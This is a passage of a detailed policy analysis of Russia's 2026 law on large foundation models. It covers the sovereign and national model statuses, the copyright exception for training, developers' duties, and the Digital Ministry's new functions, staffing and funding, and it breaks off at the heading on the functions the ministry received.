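| Development | The Russian developer does the work at every stage | The Russian developer sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole development process, including training | No such condition |
| Open components | No express permission for foreign ones | Russian or foreign components under an open licence, including other large foundation models |
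| Law and values | Confirmation that the model conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

The ownership rule allows a foreign partner to hold a minority stake, which Denuo sees as an opportunity for joint ventures. But a stake held by a Russian founder with a second passport does not count towards the required majority.

Reproducibility requires the developer to be able to repeat the training process, not just keep a copy of the finished model. Denuo notes that this includes the initial coefficients, the numbers a model has before training begins. A company that downloads Qwen or DeepSeek and trains it further on Russian text cannot repeat the process, because it never carried out the first and most expensive stage. It can still seek national status if the licence is open and the company controls the model's essential characteristics, such as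 its structure and configurable parameters.

It is unclear how far sovereign models may use foreign components. Rossiyskaya Gazeta writes that only domestic ones are allowed. But if all Russian AI systems use foreign components, as the companies said in their objections, then on a strict reading no existing model could qualify. SecurityLab's sources nevertheless say that Sber's model fits the sovereign category and Yandex's the national one. They must be assuming a looser reading, in which a sovereign model cannot be a reworked foreign model but its developer may use foreign programming tools. The law firms also list no condition on where the chips were made. Pepeliaev Group therefore goes too far in describing a sovereign model as completely self-sufficient in technology, unless the government later adds such a condition.

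Conformity with traditional values is the hardest condition to test. A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, including patriotism and a strong family. The forum post on LINUX.ORG.RU calls this condition the law's most unusual innovation, since officials would in effect be certifying a set of numbers. A tester would presumably put questions to the model and judge the answers. The same model can answer a question in different ways, so the result would depend on which questions the tester chose and how many bad answers counted as a failure. The law leaves all of this to a government procedure.

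### What developers must do and what they get

From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to keep their models secure. They must also write operating rules for each model that cover updates, retirement from service and restrictions on use, and keep technical documents that describe its main parameters and limitations in enough detail to assess its safety. Parliament did not list the security measures, so later acts will probably do so.

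These duties apply only to developers who have one of the two statuses, which is a little odd. A developer with neither status has no such duties, even if its model is just as large and millions of Russians use it. This makes sense if the duties are a condition of receiving support, but less sense if they are meant to protect the public.

Every provider of a large foundation model has lighter obligations. It must tell users who owns the rights to what they create with the model, and on what terms they can access, use and save it. It must also let users who generate audio or video add a notice that they used AI, in a format the provider and user agree on.

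Large online platforms must offer a similar option, though users still decide whether to apply the label. The first-reading text placed this obligation on social network owners, and deputies extended it to the owners of websites, information systems and programs with more than 500,000 users a day in Russia. According to Pepeliaev Group, the platform must also let users create personal pages and share information, have content in Russian or another language of the peoples of Russia, and be able to carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia.

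In return for their extra duties, developers with a status can receive state support and access to state data for training. According to Firm.One, they can also have their interests and liability insured, help write ethical rules, and propose changes to AI policy. The copyright exception may be the most valuable benefit.

Training a model involves copying texts, pictures or music into a computer's memory, which normally requires permission from the rights holder. Article 10 of the AI law allows this copying "exclusively" for training a sovereign or national model. The developer may use either a copy it obtained lawfully or a work that is already public and that no technical barrier protects from analysis. For the second option, the bill's first-reading version required only that the work be public or that it be free of such barriers, so a published article behind a paywall might have qualified.

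The law does not require payment to authors, and Denuo assumes that the use will be free. Denuo also warns that the exception does not affect the law on personal data. A developer that collects public web pages containing people's names and addresses still needs a legal basis for processing that information.

The exception also covers only short-term recording in memory. Developers commonly keep a training dataset for months and reuse it for the next version of a model. A publisher could argue that the exception does not cover such an archive.

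Developers of other models have to use openly licensed material or sign contracts with rights holders, so a company with a status pays less for the same data. A developer also has to train a model before officials can certify it, and if officials then refuse the status, the copying may turn out to have been an infringement. The government's procedure could solve this by granting a preliminary status.

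### Competition and foreign investors

Firm.One argues that the law increases the antitrust risks for developers. Large models require huge investment, computing power, electricity and data, so few companies can enter the market. The competition authority could find that an existing developer holds a dominant position. Article 10 of the Law on Protection of Competition would then prohibit that developer from abusing its position, for instance by refusing access to large datasets without good reason or by offering customers discriminatory terms. Firm.One thinks the risk is greatest for sovereign and national models, because their developers get state support and the government can reserve whole areas of use for these models.

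The law firm's antitrust concern is reasonable where the government makes domestic models compulsory. SecurityLab's sources named only one company for each category. If no others qualified, a hospital that had to use a sovereign model would have a single supplier. The two amendments the Duma rejected, on small businesses and state computing facilities, might have brought in more suppliers. However, the firm offers antitrust advice, so it has a reason to stress such risks. The authority would also have to define the market first, and if it counted foreign and free models as competitors, a Russian developer might look much less dominant.

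A separate draft would add the development, introduction, sale and circulation of AI technologies to the activities Russia treats as strategic, in which foreign investors need government approval for deals. Because the AI law does not define "introduction" or "circulation", Firm.One fears that the approval requirement could extend to companies that merely use AI components in their products. The draft could also hinder the joint ventures that Denuo considers possible under the AI law.

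### The decisions still to be made

The president approves the national AI strategy, and the government makes most of the other decisions. Mintsifry can already draft resolutions for the government to adopt, but it needs an express function to decide on applications or assess models afterwards. The last column of the table applies that distinction.

| Decision or task | Who is responsible | Does Mintsifry need a new function? |
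|---|---|---|
| How to register models and grant them sovereign or national status | Government | Yes, if the ministry is to receive applications, grant the status or keep the register |
| How to confirm that a model conforms to Russian law and traditional values | Government | Yes, if the ministry is to organise or carry out the checks |
| Which characteristics of a national model are essential | Government | No, the ministry only has to draft the list |
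| Where users may apply only sovereign or national models, and with what exceptions | Government, with the agreement of the Bank of Russia for banking and other financial markets | Not for the decision itself |
| How developers get data from state information systems for training | Government | Yes, if the ministry is to rule on requests |
| Which support measures to offer | Government | Not for drafting, but the ministry would need one to distribute a new kind of support |
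| Coordination of federal bodies' work on large foundation models | Government | Yes, if the government passes on the daily work |
| Analysis of how the models are developing, improvement of legal regulation, methodological support for state bodies, and incentives | Mintsifry, according to Firm.One | Yes, to bring its Regulation into line with the law |

The June version of the bill also required the FSB's agreement for access to state data. That would keep part of the decision outside any civilian ministry, even if Mintsifry handled the applications.

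It is unclear how the law identifies the body responsible for the tasks in the last row. Firm.One names Mintsifry, but sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) relies on a draft government resolution for its statement that the ministry will become the main regulator. Most likely, parliament assigned the tasks to an authorised federal body and left the government to name it. In that case, the amendment to the ministry's Regulation determines which ministry gets the work rather than only repeating the law.

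The decision on compulsory domestic models will probably matter most to users. Interfax gives state information systems as an example of the sensitive areas where the government could require them. A LINUX.ORG.RU post predicts that the requirement will also reach critical infrastructure. Mintsifry could collect proposals from the health or transport ministry and draft the list, but the government would have to adopt it.

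The government also has to decide what happens when a developer updates a certified model. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 6 August that the subject came up at meetings the Digital Economy association held with the regulator and leading technology companies. Russian developers could fall behind if they had to wait for a full check of every new version, but if no new version needed one, a company could get one model certified and then sell a very different one.

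The first provisions of the law took effect on 1 September 2026 and are mostly organisational, including the division of powers among state bodies. The provisions on the two statuses, developers' duties, labelling and copyright take effect on 1 March 2027, which left the government six months to prepare the procedures. Without a working procedure by that date, no model could obtain either status, and the copyright exception would be in force but nobody could safely rely on it. Mintsifry had drafted rules for granting the statuses by late November, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026).

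If the government makes domestic models compulsory in some field, the requirement will not apply until 1 September 2032 to other models already in use there on 1 March 2027, provided that the data stay in Russia. A bank that runs an open Chinese model on its own servers in Moscow could therefore keep it for more than five years, but a bank that sends its customers' questions to a server abroad would not qualify for the delay. The rule also gives organisations a reason to install foreign open models before March 2027, which is not what supporters of sovereign AI intended.

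Developers, providers and users are liable for violations under existing legislation. The AI law creates no new offences or fines, and only parliament could add them.

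## The July draft of twenty new functions

On 3 July 2026, four days before the State Duma's first reading of the bill that became the AI law, Mintsifry published draft amendments to its Regulation (project 169063 on the federal portal). The amendments would have added 20 AI functions. According to Newslab's *Минцифры станет главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), they also contained a clause making Mintsifry the federal body that develops and carries out state policy and legal regulation in AI.

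That clause covered more than the bill, which by then dealt only with large foundation models. Under the July draft, Mintsifry could also have made policy on small programs, such as those that read X-rays, and drafted legislation to regulate them. The ministry was asking for authority over much of what the government had just removed from the bill.

### What the ministry would have been able to do

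The business outlet RBC described the draft in detail, and SecurityLab retold its account on 6 July. Rossiyskaya Gazeta had already printed a list of functions from the ministry on the day of publication. The two accounts overlap and together describe about sixteen functions, depending on how one divides them. The table groups them by kind of power. Its last column is based on how the Russian state ordinarily divides work.

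| Kind of power | What Mintsifry would have done | What others would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and rule-making | Develop AI policy and draft laws and subordinate acts | Parliament, the president and the government adopt the main acts |
| Approval | Sign off other agencies' drafts that affect AI | The other agency writes the draft, and the government settles disputes |
| Coordination | Coordinate adoption in public administration and key industries, set priority areas, review regional digital programmes, propose ways to assess results | Ministries and regions run their own projects and budgets |
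| Guidance | Write recommendations on AI for public-sector organisations | Each organisation decides what to introduce |
| Support | Define measures for developers, including tax breaks and grants, and support the creation of large foundation models | Parliament changes the Tax Code and passes the budget |
| State data | Regulate access to state data for training models | Agencies hold the data, and the security services protect some of it |
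| Data centres | Promote their development | Other bodies deal with land and electricity |
| GosTech | Provide AI technologies to users of the platform | Agencies decide what their own services need |
| Training | Help to train specialists and review educational standards | The science ministry is responsible for the standards |
| International work | Develop cooperation on AI | The foreign ministry leads on diplomacy |

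The right to approve other agencies' drafts was probably the most important. Until then Mintsifry could only comment on them. With this right, it could have held up a health ministry order on diagnostic software until the two ministries agreed or a deputy prime minister decided between them. This would also have given it bargaining power. A health official who wanted the order out by the end of the year might have accepted Mintsifry's definition of an AI system to save time.

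CNews described the requirement as covering all draft laws and acts, but it must have meant only those that concern AI, as SecurityLab reported. Otherwise Mintsifry would have had to approve acts on subjects far outside its field. The document's rank also limited the power. A government resolution can tell ministries how to prepare a bill or a decree, but it cannot oblige a Duma deputy who writes a bill, or the president's staff, to ask a ministry for permission.

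Several of the coordinating functions duplicated the work of Grigorenko's AI subcommittee and the AI Development Center. Mintsifry may have meant to prepare the priorities for the subcommittee to approve, which would be a normal arrangement. But an agency that received separate recommendations from the centre and the ministry would have had to guess which mattered more.

The review of regional digital transformation programmes had more practical force, because a governor would have found it harder to ignore the ministry's comments on the region's own programme than its general advice on chatbots.

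The ministry would mostly have proposed support for developers rather than decided on it, since it cannot lower taxes. But it keeps the register of accredited IT companies, and companies must be accredited to get the industry's existing tax breaks. If parliament created a tax break for AI developers and used a similar register, whichever ministry kept that register would in practice decide which companies received it.

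The July draft put the development of data centres on the ministry's list, although drafters had removed support for them from the AI bill only weeks earlier. The ministry could already set technical rules for some data centres. On the same afternoon, a headline in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's news feed reported that Mintsifry had approved requirements for those of the state cloud platform. The new function would have extended the ministry's role from data centres used by the state to the industry's computing capacity in general, but not to supplying electricity.

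Unlike the others, the GosTech function would have made the ministry a supplier. Mintsifry would have provided AI tools to agencies on its platform while also recommending which AI tools agencies should introduce and approving those agencies' own rules. An official who preferred a commercial system could reasonably have doubted that the ministry's advice was neutral. One argument for the function is that a shared translation or document-search service costs less than dozens of separate purchases, and somebody has to run it.

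### The ministry's case

In July the ministry's press service presented the amendments as part of carrying out the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". The stated aim was a single approach in public administration, which requires common guidance and perhaps a shared platform. But the draft also covered "key industries" of the economy, most of which are controlled by companies.

According to CNews, the ministry argued more broadly in its supporting materials that Russia had no systematic regulation of AI, that the rights and duties of the people and companies involved were unclear, and that the state gave too little support. It said these problems held back development and could leave the country technologically behind. The ministry added that rapid development without proper control would bring much more serious risks.

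The complaint described regulation accurately. A company with a product for hospitals could have to deal with several agencies that each used different definitions. One ministry with the right to see and approve every draft could have reduced that problem, even without writing new rules itself.

The amendments could do much less to clarify rights and duties, which only a law or a court can settle. The March bill had tried to divide liability, but the June rewrite had already removed those provisions. Giving Mintsifry the right to prepare another bill would have been a first step at most.

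The ministry's claim about falling behind is the hardest to assess. CNews also reported in November that the Russian AI market was growing twice as fast as the IT market as a whole, at a time when AI had no single regulator. The ministry could still be right, because the market can grow quickly when companies buy and adapt foreign models, even as domestic developers fall further behind. But the companies that criticised the March bill had named regulation itself as a cause of delay. Whether a stronger Mintsifry would speed up development depended on how it used its powers, which the draft did not specify.

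Other governments have also been writing rules. Kirill Chernovol, a researcher at a Moscow economic policy institute, cites an OECD count of more than 80 legal acts regulating AI (Gaidar Institute, *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia*, 2026). The count supports the view that some regulation is normal, but it doesn't help choose between one lead ministry and several, since countries have done both.

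### What it might cost

Russian ministries have to estimate the cost to business when a draft may lead to new obligations, a procedure called regulatory impact assessment. The assessment for the July draft counts almost 28,000 companies and sole traders in software development and IT that regulation might affect. It excludes microbusinesses, which in Russia are broadly firms with up to 15 employees. It puts the possible cost at between 300 million and 3 billion roubles over six years.

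Spread evenly, that is about 10,700 to 107,000 roubles per firm for the whole period, or 1,800 to 17,900 roubles a year. The upper annual figure is roughly 230 dollars at the early July exchange rate of about 77 roubles to the dollar. That is less than one month's pay at the Russian minimum wage, and a software company with 50 programmers would hardly notice it.

The calculation was presented as hypothetical because, according to SecurityLab, the draft only set a framework of powers and introduced no specific requirements for companies. To estimate the cost of a rule, an official would normally work out what a firm has to do, how many hours it takes and what those hours cost, but here there was no rule to start from. The ministry might later propose safety tests for models, a yearly report, or nothing at all, so it is not surprising that the highest figure was ten times the lowest.

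The average also divides the cost among all 28,000 firms, though many of them build accounting programs or maintain websites and may never come under an AI rule. If only one firm in ten did, the same total would come to 107,000 to 1.07 million roubles for each affected firm. The count omitted businesses outside the IT industry, such as banks and hospitals, that use AI every day and could face rules as operators.

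Companies had given much larger figures in the spring, when they warned that the March bill would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40%. Their estimate and the ministry's concern different texts, but the gap between them suggests that a business could learn little about its future costs from the ministry's figure. Useful estimates would have to come later, with the individual rules.

### Was it to be the "main regulator"?

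Much of the press described the draft in terms of a single regulator. Life.ru's *Минцифры сделают главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) announced that Mintsifry "will be made" the main regulator of AI, and Newslab, a local outlet in Krasnoyarsk, wrote that it would become the main regulator. Sostav's *Минцифры может стать главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) said only that it "may". Life.ru states on its site that it receives financial support from Mintsifry, but that may not explain its wording, since Newslab's was almost the same.

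The similar headlines are not independent confirmation. Life.ru and SecurityLab both relied on RBC. IXBT's *Искусственный интеллект в России будет регулировать Минцифры* (2026) cites a news channel whose name translates roughly as "Before Everyone Else. Well, Almost".

The headlines were right that the draft was ambitious. It would have named one federal body for policy and regulation across the whole field of AI, which no earlier act had done. Vedomosti's *За Минцифры могут закрепить полномочия по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reported more precisely that the ministry had proposed to become the "authorised body" for legal regulation of AI. The phrase matters because the AI law, which the Duma passed the following week, apparently left the government to name the body responsible for several tasks, and the July draft had already proposed the ministry as a candidate.

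Neither SecurityLab nor Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists licensing, inspections, fines or similar powers among the functions. The word "regulator" may suggest such powers to readers who think of financial or medicines regulators, but Russian journalists use it for almost any body that writes rules for an industry. Mintsifry could not have ordered a developer to withdraw a model. FSTEC and the FSB would have kept their powers over critical infrastructure, and the Bank of Russia would have kept its rules for banks.

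The ministry described its role more modestly than the headlines did. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Mintsifry would "participate" in developing policy and in legal regulation, whereas Newslab and IXBT described it as the body responsible for them. The difference is large in practice, because the responsible ministry drafts the rules while a participant only comments on them. Newslab linked to the draft on the portal and described a particular clause, so its version is more likely to reflect the text. The press service may have chosen a modest verb when the other ministries had yet to agree.

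### The public discussion

By late August the ministry had prepared a revised draft and materials on the results of the public discussion. CNews obtained both and reported on them on 26 August in *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). The revised draft kept the ministry as the single centre through which drafts on AI would pass.

In July the ministry's press service had talked about consistent administration and adoption, but in August the stated purpose was mainly the security of society and the state. The ministry argued that Russia had to develop AI to avoid falling behind, but that without state control AI could endanger people's lives and health. It saw possible threats from developers, owners of AI services and operators (businesses that use AI systems in their work).

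These categories closely resemble those in the March bill, so the ministry may have reused its spring analysis. If so, it had accepted the narrower bill but kept its earlier view of what the state should eventually regulate.

The sharpest dispute concerned large online marketplaces such as Ozon and Wildberries, which the ministry counted among the largest operators of AI. At the last moment, business lobbyists asked the ministry to leave marketplaces out, arguing that their costs would rise, but it refused. The request presumably concerned the list of affected businesses in the cost assessment, because a ministry's Regulation does not list companies with duties. The refusal therefore imposed no costs on Ozon that autumn, but it showed that the ministry expected later rules to apply to marketplaces.

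CNews put the preliminary cost to developers, service owners and operators at almost 3 billion roubles, close to the top of the July range. The July count covered software and IT firms, but a marketplace is at least partly a retailer. The ministry had either widened the group without changing the total much or always treated marketplaces as IT companies. In both cases, the lobbyists' point about the uncertainty was fair, though they had an obvious interest in making it.

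Experts who spoke to CNews backed control over marketplaces, calling online trade the main place where ordinary people encounter the negative effects of AI. They are plausibly right about exposure, since far more Russians shop online in a given week than have a medical scan read by a computer. But a focus on marketplaces fits less well with the ministry's concern for life and health. Ranking the work by severity of harm would probably not put shopping first, because a misleading product picture or a price set by an algorithm mostly costs the buyer money, while a mistake by a medical program or a driverless lorry can kill.

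The AI law would not have helped Mintsifry much in regulating a marketplace's recommendation system either, because it does not cover such systems. The ministry would have needed another legal basis, most likely a new federal law.

Experts were less comfortable with the overall expansion of the ministry's role. According to CNews' later summary of the August reactions, they called it a *sverkhzadacha* and saw it as ambiguous. *Sverkhzadacha* can mean an extraordinarily difficult task, but Russians also use it in the theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski's sense of the overriding aim behind everything a character does. The experts may have meant that the job was too big for one ministry, that it was very important, or both.

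There is a good case for the first reading. AI now appears in rules on hospitals, schools, lorries and loans, so the number of drafts awaiting Mintsifry's approval would have grown every year. Its staff would have needed some medical knowledge to judge an order on diagnostic software properly. Without it, they could have approved the order with little scrutiny or delayed it while they sought advice. The work would have been manageable if the ministry had checked only definitions and the use of data, but a general right of approval would not have required it to limit its checks in this way.

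RBC reported in July that Mintsifry would have two AI departments instead of one. More staff would help with the volume of drafts, but the ministry would still have the conflicting jobs of promoting AI, supplying it through GosTech and protecting the public from it. Many governments combine promotion and control in one ministry, at least while an industry is young. The usual worry is that such a ministry will favour promotion because it has targets and a budget attached.

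### Why 1 September passed

The July draft of the ministry's new functions was to take effect on 1 September 2026, the same day as the AI law's division of powers among state bodies.

The timetable left less than two months for a procedure that often takes longer. Six days before the planned start, CNews was still reporting on the results of the public discussion, and it gave 1 October as the earliest date for the revised version. The other ministries had to agree to the text before the government could consider, sign and publish it. They had an obvious reason to contest the right of approval, because each ministry that accepted it would give up some of its own freedom.

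Deputies had also rewritten parts of the AI bill after Mintsifry published its amendments, so the ministry had to check its draft against the final law. This probably explains some of the delay, though disagreement between ministries could explain as much or more.

The October date also passed, and on the morning of 3 November Kommersant was still describing the amendments as a draft that the government was about to consider. By then, the AI law's division of powers had been in force for two months without the matching entries in the ministry's Regulation. This probably did little practical damage, because Mintsifry could prepare rules for the government under its existing responsibility for IT, and no developer could apply for a status before March. The delay mainly left the ministry less time to write the procedures those applications would depend on.

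## Staff and money for AI adoption

The amendment to the Regulation could give Mintsifry tasks, but not the staff or money to carry them out. While the draft was still going through the government, the ministry was also reorganising its AI staff and preparing new subsidies.

### One department or two

Before the reorganisation, a single department for "the development of artificial intelligence and big data" handled both the creation of AI and its use by the state. RBC reported in July that two departments would replace it, according to SecurityLab. One, for the development of AI and information technologies, would work on development, and the other, for the introduction of AI services and digital platforms, would bring finished AI products into the public sector. Under that plan, a company seeking support for a new language model would presumably have dealt with the first department, and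 a tax office that wanted an existing program to sort its letters would have dealt with the second.

On 29 October Vedomosti reported a different split, in which the ministry had separated AI and big data into two departments and deputy minister Grigory Borisenko would continue to oversee both. CNews mentioned a separate department for AI development five days later, but it cited Vedomosti, so its report is not evidence of a further change.

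The July and October accounts most likely describe one reorganisation rather than two in four months. In both, the ministry splits the same combined department in two. If it had carried out the July version at once, it would have had no department for AI and big data left to divide in October. RBC was probably reporting a plan in July, and the ministry seems to have changed how it would divide the department before carrying the plan out.

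The July plan divided the work between the two departments by stage, giving development to one and adoption to the other. The October version divides it by subject, which makes it less clear which one helps agencies introduce AI. A developer that wants state data to train a medical model might need both departments, one for the model and one for the data.

Borisenko also manages the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", so one deputy minister is responsible for both departments and the main spending programme. He can settle disagreements between the departments himself, but a lot of work depends on his attention. Splitting a department gives each half its own director, which may speed up decisions, but it does not in itself add specialists.

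The government also changed the deputy prime minister overseeing them that week. On 30 October CNews reported that Dmitry Chernyshenko, who had overseen digital and telecoms matters before Grigorenko, was taking them over again. His new responsibilities include state policy on the use of AI, according to Prime's *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026).

Four days before the government was due to consider the new functions, Chernyshenko replaced Grigorenko as the deputy prime minister Shadaev would rely on in disputes with other ministries. Grigorenko heads the AI subcommittee under a separate directive, so the new division of responsibilities would not automatically pass that post to Chernyshenko. If Grigorenko kept it, Shadaev would have to work with Chernyshenko on policy and Grigorenko on the subcommittee's decisions.

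### The federal project and the money around it

The state spends "tens of billions" of roubles on introducing AI, according to CNews. Mintsifry manages the federal project, but it probably does not control all of that money, because agencies can also pay for AI from their own IT budgets.

The planners of the first federal project relied on those budgets from the start. In early 2020 they proposed almost 90 billion roubles of direct federal spending up to 2024. By August they had cut the figure to 22.4 billion, according to a press article that the IT company Korus Consulting reprinted as *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020). The lower figure averages 5.6 billion a year over the project's four years. The article's source was a letter of 13 August from Maxim Parshin, a deputy minister at what is now Mintsifry, to the other federal bodies.

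The planners wanted to make up some of the difference from federal bodies' own digitalisation budgets. This held up agreement on the document, as each agency would have had to set aside part of its budget for someone else's programme. Experts quoted in the article also warned that the state's interest in new technologies comes in cycles and that the pandemic might draw attention elsewhere.

Coordination is easier when the coordinator contributes its own money. A project manager can give an agency a target for AI, but if the agency is paying, it can still choose to replace its old servers first.

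The state also funds AI companies from outside the federal project, so that project's budget alone would understate what it spends on them. In February 2026 small firms could apply for 12-month AI grants of up to 5 million roubles under another federal project, "Domestic Solutions", according to mert.tatarstan.ru's *Entrepreneurs and scientists of Tatarstan are invited to the competition of projects* (2026). The "Development-AI" competition offered small firms up to 30 million roubles, with applications open until 20 July. Its subjects ranged from computer vision and speech recognition to foundation models for applied tasks, as digital.tatarstan.ru's *IT companies of Tatarstan can take part in the Development-AI competition* (2026) shows.

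Larger sums go through the Russian Fund for the Development of Information Technologies (RFRIT), which gives grants for domestic software. www1.ru (2025) gives its planned funding for "especially significant projects", a category for software that replaces foreign products:

| Year | Planned grants, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.563 |
| 2026 | 4.551 |
| 2027 | 4.538 |

AI is only part of this programme. A project has to reduce dependence on foreign technology, reach the highest level of technological readiness, and eventually be listed in the state's registers of Russian software and electronics. Individual grants range from 10 million to 6 billion roubles. Between 2019 and May 2025 the fund supported 181 projects with more than 28.5 billion roubles, an average of about 157 million.

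### A larger share for AI projects

In August Grigorenko's office said the government was considering whether to raise the state's share of the cost of such projects from 50% to 80%. It also announced 24 more especially significant projects, with uses in industry, trade, agriculture and transport, according to Govorit Moskva's *Кабмин проработает дополнительные меры господдержки ИИ-проектов* (2026). By 11 September the government had raised the share to 80% for projects based on Russian AI and for projects at defence companies, Kommersant reported.

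If an AI project costs 200 million roubles, the company must pay 100 million itself if a grant covers 50% of the cost, but only 40 million if it covers 80%.

The higher share also uses up the fund's money faster. If every grant covered half of a project's cost, the 4.551 billion roubles planned for 2026 would support projects worth about 9.1 billion, compared with about 5.7 billion if every grant covered 80%. The real effect will be smaller because the higher limit applies only to AI and defence projects, but without a bigger budget the government will be covering a larger share of the costs of fewer projects.

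The government also relaxed the conditions, because applications in the previous round had not fully met them. Applicants can now make a commitment either on revenue or on supplying the product to other customers after the project ends. This suggests that more than a shortage of money was holding the programme back.

### The October loan and grant scheme

On 6 October Kommersant reported that Mintsifry wanted to spend up to 10 billion roubles a year on subsidised loans for AI projects and grants for pilot tests. That is about 118 million dollars at the early October exchange rate, and more than twice RFRIT's planned grants for 2026. The newspaper's short version, *На внедрение ИИ планируют выделять до 10 млрд руб. ежегодно* (2026), described the money as funding for AI adoption.

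Grants and subsidised loans suit different stages of a project. In a pilot, a customer tries a product on a small scale before deciding whether to buy it. A hospital might run an X-ray program alongside its own doctors for three months and compare the results. A grant for the pilot lowers the risk for both sides, since neither knows yet whether the program works there. A subsidised loan fits the next stage better, when the product works but the company has to pay for servers and installation before it earns anything. In such schemes, the state usually compensates the bank for charging less than the market rate. The company still has to repay the loan, so loans are of little use to a start-up with no steady income.

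Kommersant's longer report suggests that the ministry intended the scheme for narrower AI products as well as for sovereign and national models. If so, the scheme would reach well beyond the AI law, and the developer of the X-ray program could apply for a pilot grant even though the program cannot obtain either status. This would make sense because the ministry's task is adoption, and much of the AI that hospitals, farms and factories can use is specialised.

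Businesses supported the idea but wanted clearer and more detailed selection criteria. "AI project" can describe both a new diagnostic system and an ordinary accounting program with a chatbot attached, so a loose definition would invite applications for ordinary software with minor AI features.

It is also unclear who would choose the recipients. RFRIT would be an obvious candidate, but Vedomosti reported on 26 October that the FSI, the state fund for small technology companies, might take over RFRIT's job of giving AI grants to small firms and start-ups. If the FSI still reports to the economy ministry on AI grants, as it had to in 2023, Mintsifry could lose some influence over grants to small firms just as it gains a formal role in coordinating AI. Mintsifry could keep much of that influence by writing the selection criteria.

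The 10 billion roubles had been proposed but not allocated. On 3 November Kommersant still wrote that the ministry "plans" the measures and that the total "may" reach that amount. The government normally sends its draft budget to the Duma around the beginning of October, so money for 2027 would have to be in that draft already or come from an amendment or a later redistribution. Companies cannot count on the scheme until the money is allocated.

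Kommersant's November summary also gives no interest rate, loan size or share of pilot costs. Without those terms, nobody can calculate how much the scheme would save a particular project.

### Other proposals

The October scheme was one of several ideas for supporting AI in the second half of 2026. rb.ru's *В России обсуждают новые меры поддержки ИИ-отрасли* (2026) describes the largest, a package for AI developers and data-centre owners.

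| Proposal | Who would benefit | Amount, roubles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support package, July | AI developers and data-centre owners | 71.7 billion a year | rb.ru |
| Investment tax deduction, September | Developers of sovereign and national models | Up to 20 billion per company | CNews |
| Infrastructure vouchers, October | AI development teams | 0.5 to 3 million per team | Vedomosti |

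The October scheme would cost about a seventh as much as the July package. It may be part of the package or a substitute for it.

The tax deduction would mostly help companies that are already rich, because only a business with a very large tax bill could use anything close to 20 billion roubles. Sber is much more likely to have such a bill than a new developer. CNews calls the deduction regional, and such deductions normally reduce the profit tax a company pays to its region. The regions would then bear much of the cost unless the federal government compensated them.

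The vouchers would do more for small teams, which could use them even without taxable profits. They would help pay for infrastructure, which for an AI developer mainly means computing power. But 3 million roubles is a tenth of the largest "Development-AI" grant. It might pay for experiments with an existing model, but not for training a large one from scratch.

Kommersant reported in September that Mintsifry and companies were also discussing subsidies for Russian-language datasets. Several research teams could then use the same set of legal or medical texts, for example, instead of each paying to assemble its own. Experts warned that without rules on later use, the money could go to large companies and the datasets could go unused. The ministry could largely address these problems by making recipients share the data on fair terms, although a company that had paid part of the cost might object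 to helping its competitors.

Large companies can already influence which measures are chosen. According to Vedomosti, in June the Digital Economy association, a group of large technology businesses, was to host a working group on AI support within the government's AI subcommittee. Its members know what developers lack, but some of them could also receive the support they recommend.

### Whether the resources match the task

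At a cabinet briefing in Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, Ilya Nachvin said Russia was not overtaking the United States and China because it did not have "trillions of dollars to invest". Realnoe Vremya's *Ilya Nachvin* reports that Tatarstan plans to spend 5 billion roubles on AI between 2026 and 2030. Its plans for 2026 included two AI laboratories, a chatbot for farmers, AI clubs for schoolchildren and the use of AI to check homework.

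Nachvin is right that sums like these will not pay for a race to build the world's best models. Adoption costs much less because a school that checks homework with AI, for example, can use an existing model. Ten billion roubles a year could make a noticeable difference to adoption.

In June, Grigorenko counted nearly 200 government targets for AI adoption. If the ministry divided the October scheme's money equally among them, each would get about 50 million roubles a year, enough for a few pilots but rarely for introducing a system in every region. The agencies and companies that use the AI would still pay most of the cost.

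Whether the ministry has the right staff for the work is harder to judge. In August, experts assessed its proposed regulatory role. A grant scheme involves different work, because someone has to check whether a pilot is worth funding and later whether it succeeded. A fund can do much of this checking, but officials still have to decide what counts as success.

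## The November decision and the text that was adopted

On the morning of 3 November 2026, Russian news outlets reported that the government was about to let Mintsifry coordinate the adoption of AI. A week later, ComNews listed the functions the ministry had received. All of them concerned large foundation models, and coordinating AI adoption was not among them.

### What the government announced

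Interfax carried the news from the government's press service. Kommersant published its version at 5:19 a.m., before the session, and wrote that the government planned to give the ministry powers for the "detailed coordination" of the introduction of AI technologies. The phrase covered AI in general and did not mention large foundation models.

By midday CNews was describing the coordination of "all" measures for introducing AI, which would include everything from a tax office's letter-sorting program to a hospital's X-ray software. CNews also credited Interfax, so "all" may be a journalist's paraphrase. But CNews had obtained the ministry's revised draft in August and could have been drawing on it. Shortly before 6 p.m. rb.ru wrote more cautiously that the ministry "may" begin coordinating, and still described the session as upcoming.

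"Detailed coordination" is not a usual term in the regulations of Russian ministries. It could mean that Mintsifry would be closely involved in other bodies' projects, checking each ministry's timetable and asking about every delay. It could also mean that the amendment would set out Mintsifry's coordinating functions in detail. A press officer could easily have produced the phrase by shortening a long official title, in which case it would be little evidence of how closely Mintsifry could supervise other bodies.

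### When the government adopted it

The government adopted the amendment as Resolution No. 1461, "On Amendments to Resolution of the Government of the Russian Federation of 2 June 2008 No. 418". ComNews reported this number and title on 10 November, but not the dates of signature, official publication or entry into force. If the session went ahead as planned, the government adopted the resolution between 3 and 10 November.

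That period contained only five working days, including the first and last, because of a weekend and the public holiday on 4 November. The text was therefore probably almost final when it reached the session. The government can approve a draft on condition that officials correct it afterwards, but a complete rewrite in that time would have been unusual, since other ministries would have had to agree to it again.

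Under a 1996 presidential decree, government acts that determine the legal status of federal executive bodies take effect seven days after official publication, unless the government sets another date. If the government had published No. 1461 by the day of ComNews's report, the ministry's new functions would have taken effect by 18 November under this rule.

### The functions the ministry received

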